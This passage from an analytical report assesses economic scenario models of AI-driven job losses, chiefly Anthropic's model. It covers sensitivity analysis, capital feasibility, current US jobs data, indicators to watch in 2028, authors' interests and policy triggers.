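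### Measured and chosen inputs

Korinek and colleagues measured most of their figures for the labour market before AI, and all three scenarios share them.

Seven inputs differ between the scenarios: reach, the adoption share, the productivity gain, the automation share, the new-task ratio, the switching discount and the speed at which employers outside office work advertise jobs. The paper's parameter list labels the 2030 values of all seven as "scenario assumptions".

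The label is fair because nobody can measure 2030, but little of the result comes from measurement. Reach and adoption do have measured starting points in mid-2026. With those two values and the extreme scenario's settings for everything else, the paper's formula gives a long-run fall in cognitive jobs of 0.8 percent, compared with 23.4 percent in the extreme scenario. Almost all of the scenario's fall therefore comes from assumptions about the next three and a half years.

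The inputs in the other cases are no better. OpenAI had a language model answer two of its three questions about each occupation. Citrini Research chose events for a story, and experts chose the scores behind the UK scenarios. Acemoglu's inputs come from published research that anyone can check, but they describe earlier AI.

### Varying the inputs together

The usual way to test a model is to change one input, put it back, and change the next. Andrea Saltelli, a leading writer on sensitivity analysis, has long criticised this practice because it misses most of the possible combinations. If each input is one side of a box, every point in the box is a combination of inputs. Changing one input at a time never leads outside the ball that just fits inside the box. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that fills 79 percent of a square. With nine, the number of inputs the Anthropic paper varies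 at some point, it fills less than 1 percent.

Global sensitivity analysis avoids this problem. The analyst gives every input a range, runs the model on many combinations of values drawn from all the ranges at once, and works out how much of the variation in the results each input explains. The variation that no single input explains comes from inputs acting together.

Korinek and colleagues did not publish an analysis of this kind. Their survey of the public came closest. Each respondent's answers set five inputs at once, but four others stayed fixed.

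The paper's formula for cognitive employment is simple enough that you can work through a small version by hand. Each of the five AI inputs can take its modest, substantial or extreme value, which gives 243 combinations. The table shows what explains the variation in how much work people lose across them.

| Source of the variation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Adoption share | 38% |
| Reach | 32% |
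| New-task ratio | 13% |
| Automation share | 5% |
| Productivity gain | under 1% |
| Inputs acting together | 12% |

In 141 of the 243 combinations, cognitive employment falls by less than 5 percent in the long run. It falls by a fifth or more in only four. The extreme and modest scenarios are therefore each in a far corner of the range that the authors consider.

These counts treat the inputs as unrelated, so they are not probabilities. If AI became much more reliable, firms would probably use it more, let it work alone more often and save more each time, which would make the extreme corner more likely than four in 243. The three scenarios make the opposite assumption, that all the inputs move together. The shares also depend on the range chosen for each input. The automation share looks unimportant partly because it varies only from 0.5 to 0.9, and a range starting at 0.2 would have made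 it look more important.

For its first set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes and discarded those of the 32 combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. Experts then voted on the remaining 13 to pick the five most diverse and informative. Readers can't see the results of the other eight. BCG's range of 10 to 15 percent reflects uncertainty about one input, how far growing demand offsets job losses, so it is much too narrow as a guide to what could happen.

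### Results that follow from the structure

Some results stay the same whatever numbers go into a model. In Anthropic's model, there can be no spending spiral, nobody gives up looking for work because of AI, and office employment can only shrink. Physical work is also safe because the model assumes no advanced robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

Anthropic has already changed the model's structure in ways that affect the headline results. It says several of the 18 economists who commented on a draft pointed out that AI might raise the returns to capital and that pay in exposed occupations might diverge from pay elsewhere. The model now includes both. In the extreme scenario, the 11.5 percent pay cut for office workers and the 33.6 percent rise for everyone else both depend on letting pay diverge.

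Anthropic also lists criticisms that it has not yet addressed, without naming the critics. The right-hand column gives the probable effect of accepting each one.

| Reviewers' open criticism | Probable effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Exposed occupations may grow instead of shrinking | Fewer office jobs lost, or none |
| The model does not follow individual workers | Larger losses for displaced people, similar unemployment |
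| It leaves out the demand created by building data centres | Lower unemployment while the building lasts |
| AI may speed up technological progress more than assumed | Higher GDP, and more automation if the research improves AI |
| The extreme scenario is better read as a thought experiment | A lower top of the range |
| The modest scenario understates what is already visible | A higher bottom of the range |

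The criticism about data centres matters most for the next year or two. Construction crews and chip factories are hiring now, while most of the displacement in the scenarios comes after 2027. Total employment could therefore look healthy even if AI were already reducing demand for office workers, and it could weaken suddenly when construction slowed.

Citrini's memo has the opposite fault, because its structure makes a crash almost inevitable. Oxford Economics' *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* argues that unemployment would soar only if AI both brought huge productivity gains and mostly replaced workers. It also argues that governments and central banks would probably loosen policy in response.

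The point about looser policy is strong, but the condition about productivity is less secure. In Anthropic's model, AI that barely cuts costs displaces nearly as many people as excellent AI. But the model leaves out the cost of reorganising a firm, and few managers would reorganise to save 1 percent. Oxford Economics is probably right that large job losses need a large productivity gain, though the gain could be much less than huge.

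### Could anyone build the equipment?

A scenario can have plausible inputs and still imply something impossible. Capital is the easiest quantity to check in Anthropic's model, because automated work needs equipment. Korinek and colleagues report the extra capital only as a percentage, so the dollar figures below come from simple arithmetic on the paper's numbers.

*How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts US GDP without AI at $33.56 trillion at the start of 2030 in its model. The model's capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, or $117 trillion.

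| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra capital at the start of 2030 | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| The same in dollars | $2.7 trillion | $16 trillion | $66 trillion |
| Of which already in place in mid-2026, by the model's formulas | $0.9 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
| Extra capital needed per year until 2030 | $0.5 trillion | $4 trillion | $18 trillion |
| Compared with AI investment of $650 billion a year | 0.8 times | 6 times | 28 times |

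Citadel Securities gave the $650 billion figure in February 2026. According to the Government Office for Science, the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. If investment of $650 billion a year doubled every two years, it would total about $4.4 trillion between mid-2026 and 2030. That is more than twice what the modest scenario needs, but less than a third of what the substantial scenario needs.

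In the extreme scenario, half of the extra capital arrives in the last year. The model's formulas put the capital stock about 29 percent above its no-AI path at the start of 2029 and 56 percent above it a year later. To get there, the United States would have to invest about $43 trillion during 2029, including the replacement of worn-out equipment. It would produce only about $41 trillion, so it would fall short even if Americans consumed nothing.

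The best reply is that the money can come from abroad, which is partly why Korinek and colleagues set the capital supply elasticity fairly high. But even if Americans saved a quarter of their income, a large share, foreigners would have to supply more than $30 trillion in 2029. The factories that make chips, transformers and turbines would also have to expand before the orders arrived.

Another reply is that computing keeps getting cheaper. In the extreme scenario, AI does a piece of work for 45 percent of what a person costs. If AI cost 20 percent instead, spending on automated work and the value of the equipment behind it would both be about a third lower.

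The model also assumes that equipment loses only 5 percent of its value each year, which suits buildings better than chips. About $39 trillion of the $66 trillion would run automated work, and the rest would be ordinary buildings and machines for a richer economy. If AI equipment lost a quarter of its value each year, owners would have to charge more rent per dollar invested, so the same rental income would support only about $16 trillion of it. Firms would then spend about $4 trillion a year just to keep that stock from shrinking.

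Even with these replies, the extreme scenario looks unachievable by 2030 unless AI is much cheaper than the scenario assumes. The substantial scenario is possible but would require investment to more than double every year from now on.

Scarce capital wouldn't necessarily make office jobs safer. With a capital supply elasticity of 1, the extreme scenario needs about $39 trillion of extra capital instead of $66 trillion, and equipment becomes about 46 percent more expensive relative to the average wage. Under the paper's condition, that relative price would have to rise by more than 120 percent before firms gave work back to people. Scarce equipment would save jobs mainly if firms could not get it at any reasonable price and had to use AI for less work, but the model doesn't link AI adoption to the supply of equipment.

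Citrini's timing passes the equivalent check. For unemployment to rise from 4.0 percent in November 2026 to 10.2 percent in June 2028, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by more than half a million a month. That speed has a precedent, since US unemployment doubled in under two years after the end of 2007, though a financial crisis caused it.

### What the job figures can rule out so far

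The latest US jobs figures are weak but not alarming. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, and revisions took another 78,000 off the totals for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The details in Rainey don't look like the displacement of office workers. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs and transport and warehousing lost 13,000, while manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by investment in AI, and construction gained 8,000. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because he thought employers were running out of people to hire.

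Even two years of employment figures can't settle whether the model is right, because ordinary changes in the population are larger than the effect it predicts. By the model's formulas, AI had reduced cognitive employment by 0.3 percent in mid-2026 in the modest scenario and by 0.8 percent in the extreme one. That is between 300,000 and 800,000 of the roughly 100 million people in cognitive jobs. By comparison, the US labour force shrank by a million over the year to November.

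The breakdown by occupation doesn't help much either. Unemployment has risen less in OpenAI's at-risk occupations than in some others, but OpenAI warns that the effects may appear first in hiring, entry-level openings or wages. McCrory finds that employers are hiring fewer young people for highly exposed roles, which fits that warning. Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on starting pay in these occupations as mixed. The most suggestive evidence so far concerns young workers, whom their model leaves out.

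Korinek and colleagues conclude that "none of the three can be ruled out". They suggest that the data show little effect so far either because AI's effects are small or because the economy is at the very beginning of a much larger change. In a talk at Harvard in September 2026, McCrory explained why the gains might be delayed. Firms must first pay to reorganise their data and their work, and the gains come later, according to a Chinese report of the talk (Zhao, 2026, *Anthropic's chief economist looks ahead to the AI future*). Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because results dip before they rise.

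The data rule out anything much faster than the extreme scenario. Amodei warned in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20 percent within as little as a year, and that did not happen.

The scenarios also differ in their assumptions about the present. The extreme one keeps the automation share at 0.9 throughout, so it assumes AI already does 90 percent of its work alone. McCrory told the Harvard audience that Anthropic's usage data look more like a technology that makes skilled people more productive than one that replaces workers on a large scale. If he is right, the automation share in mid-2026 is below 0.9 and would have to rise for the extreme scenario to come about.

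The switching discount applies from 2024, so researchers could test it now. If job openings are at normal levels, the discount would cut the share of cognitive job-finders who leave cognitive work from 19 percent to about 10 percent in the substantial scenario and about 5 percent in the extreme one. The Current Population Survey records these moves every month. If the share is still near 19 percent, these scenarios probably exaggerate how hard it is to change occupation, at least until large numbers of people try to switch at the same time.

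### Indicators to watch

The scenarios start to separate clearly in 2028. The table gives rough mid-2028 values from the model's formulas. For the extreme scenario, GDP growth and extra capital include an estimated allowance for unemployment.

| Mid-2028 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 2.6% | 5.3% | 12% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.3% | 3.8% | about 8% |
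| Fall in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Fall in the labour share since mid-2026 | 0.2 points | 1.2 points | 5 points |
| Extra capital since mid-2026 | $0.8 trillion | $5 trillion | $19 trillion |

GDP growth above 5 percent for a full year would be strong evidence for something like the extreme scenario, since growth in the dot-com boom peaked at 4.7 percent in 1999. Growth of 3 to 4 percent would be ambiguous because ordinary booms also reach it.

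A fall of more than 3 percentage points in the labour share over two years would also be hard to explain without AI. Korinek and colleagues note that the 4-point fall in their "substantial" scenario is almost as large as the US decline over the four decades after 1980. Smaller falls would be weak evidence of an AI effect, because statisticians revise the labour share and disagree about what to include in it.

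Cognitive employment is harder to interpret because a recession would reduce it too. The gap between the unemployment rates of cognitive and other workers is more useful. In normal times, the model's cognitive rate is 2.5 points below the other. A recession usually raises both rates, but AI displacement raises the cognitive rate and lowers the other. By 2030 the two rates are almost equal in the substantial scenario, and in the extreme scenario the cognitive rate is more than four times the other. If the gap shrank to less than 1 point without a recession, the modest scenario would be very unlikely.

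None of these would show early on whether AI was replacing people or assisting them, which largely determines how many jobs are lost. The government could find out by adding two questions to its survey of firms. Firms would report what share of AI's output reaches customers or colleagues before anyone has read it, and how many hours of work they have created that did not exist before they used AI. An unread share near 0.5 would fit the modest scenario, and a share near 0.9 would fit the extreme one.

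### Who made the models

Authors other than Anthropic, OpenAI and BCG also have something to gain. According to Bloomberg, Citrini Research was a lesser-known firm before its memo moved share prices, so the attention was valuable to it. Fortune (2026) reported that Citadel Securities had "swiftly dismantled" the memo, but Citadel Securities trades shares and doesn't benefit from a panic it can't predict. The UK government leaves its own policies out of its scenarios, which is sensible for testing those policies but also means it doesn't have to estimate how well they would work.

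Anthropic has an interest in the results beyond selling Claude, because it plans to use the model to decide which research on job losses to fund and which policies to propose. The results will therefore affect its lobbying as well as its image. Korinek and colleagues also disclose that they used Claude as a research and writing assistant. On the other hand, McCrory suggested at Harvard that governments might tax AI use, as they tax carbon or tobacco, to discourage companies from automating too much. A tax on tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, would fall directly on Anthropic's product.

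Anthropic published its equations, so outsiders can check its model instead of trusting the company's good intentions. The calculations above would be impossible without those equations. Nobody outside BCG can run a similar check on its estimates for 1,500 roles.

### Using a scenario that has no probability

The Government Office for Science deliberately left probabilities out of its scenarios. It argues that when even the range of outcomes is unknown, more data or probability calculations won't remove the uncertainty, and that scenarios are better used to test whether a policy would work in different futures. This works well for finding weaknesses, because an official doesn't have to decide how likely benefit claims are to triple before asking whether the system could process them.

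When a paper doesn't say which scenario is more likely, readers tend to decide for themselves. The Euronews headline *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) mentions only the extreme scenario, though the paper gives it no more weight than the modest one. Someone who sees only the headline will probably take it for a forecast.

Probabilities also matter once a policy costs money. Suppose preparing unemployment insurance for a surge in claims would cost $20 billion, and would prevent $400 billion of harm in the extreme scenario and none in the others. The preparation is worth paying for if the extreme scenario has more than a 5 percent chance. To decide, a government only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 5 percent.

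The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed would mostly be below it. They gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance, and the typical economist thought that even then unemployment had only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 9.9 percent in 2030. Multiplying the two gives about a 1.4 percent chance of both happening. Anthropic's survey found that around 10 percent of Americans hold views in line with the extreme scenario, and those people should want the money spent.

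If a forecast gives probabilities, events can show it to be badly wrong. *AI Employment Futures* (2026), an interactive scenario tool, combines its scenarios with odds from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In February 2026 bettors gave a 37 percent chance that US unemployment would exceed 5 percent that year and a 4 percent chance that it would exceed 10 percent. By November the rate was 4.0 percent. This one result is weak evidence about the bettors' judgement, because an event with a 37 percent chance usually doesn't happen and only small sums were at stake. A long record of such bets would be better evidence.

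A government can decide on its most expensive policies in advance and start them only if evidence shows they are needed. In the extreme scenario, keeping office workers' income at the level it would have reached without AI would cost about 9 percent of GDP, or $4 trillion a year. No legislature would commit to that now based on a scenario, but one could pass a law that extends benefits automatically once certain indicators cross a threshold. The share of adults aged 25 to 54 who have a job would be a better trigger than the headline unemployment rate, which misses people who stop looking for work.
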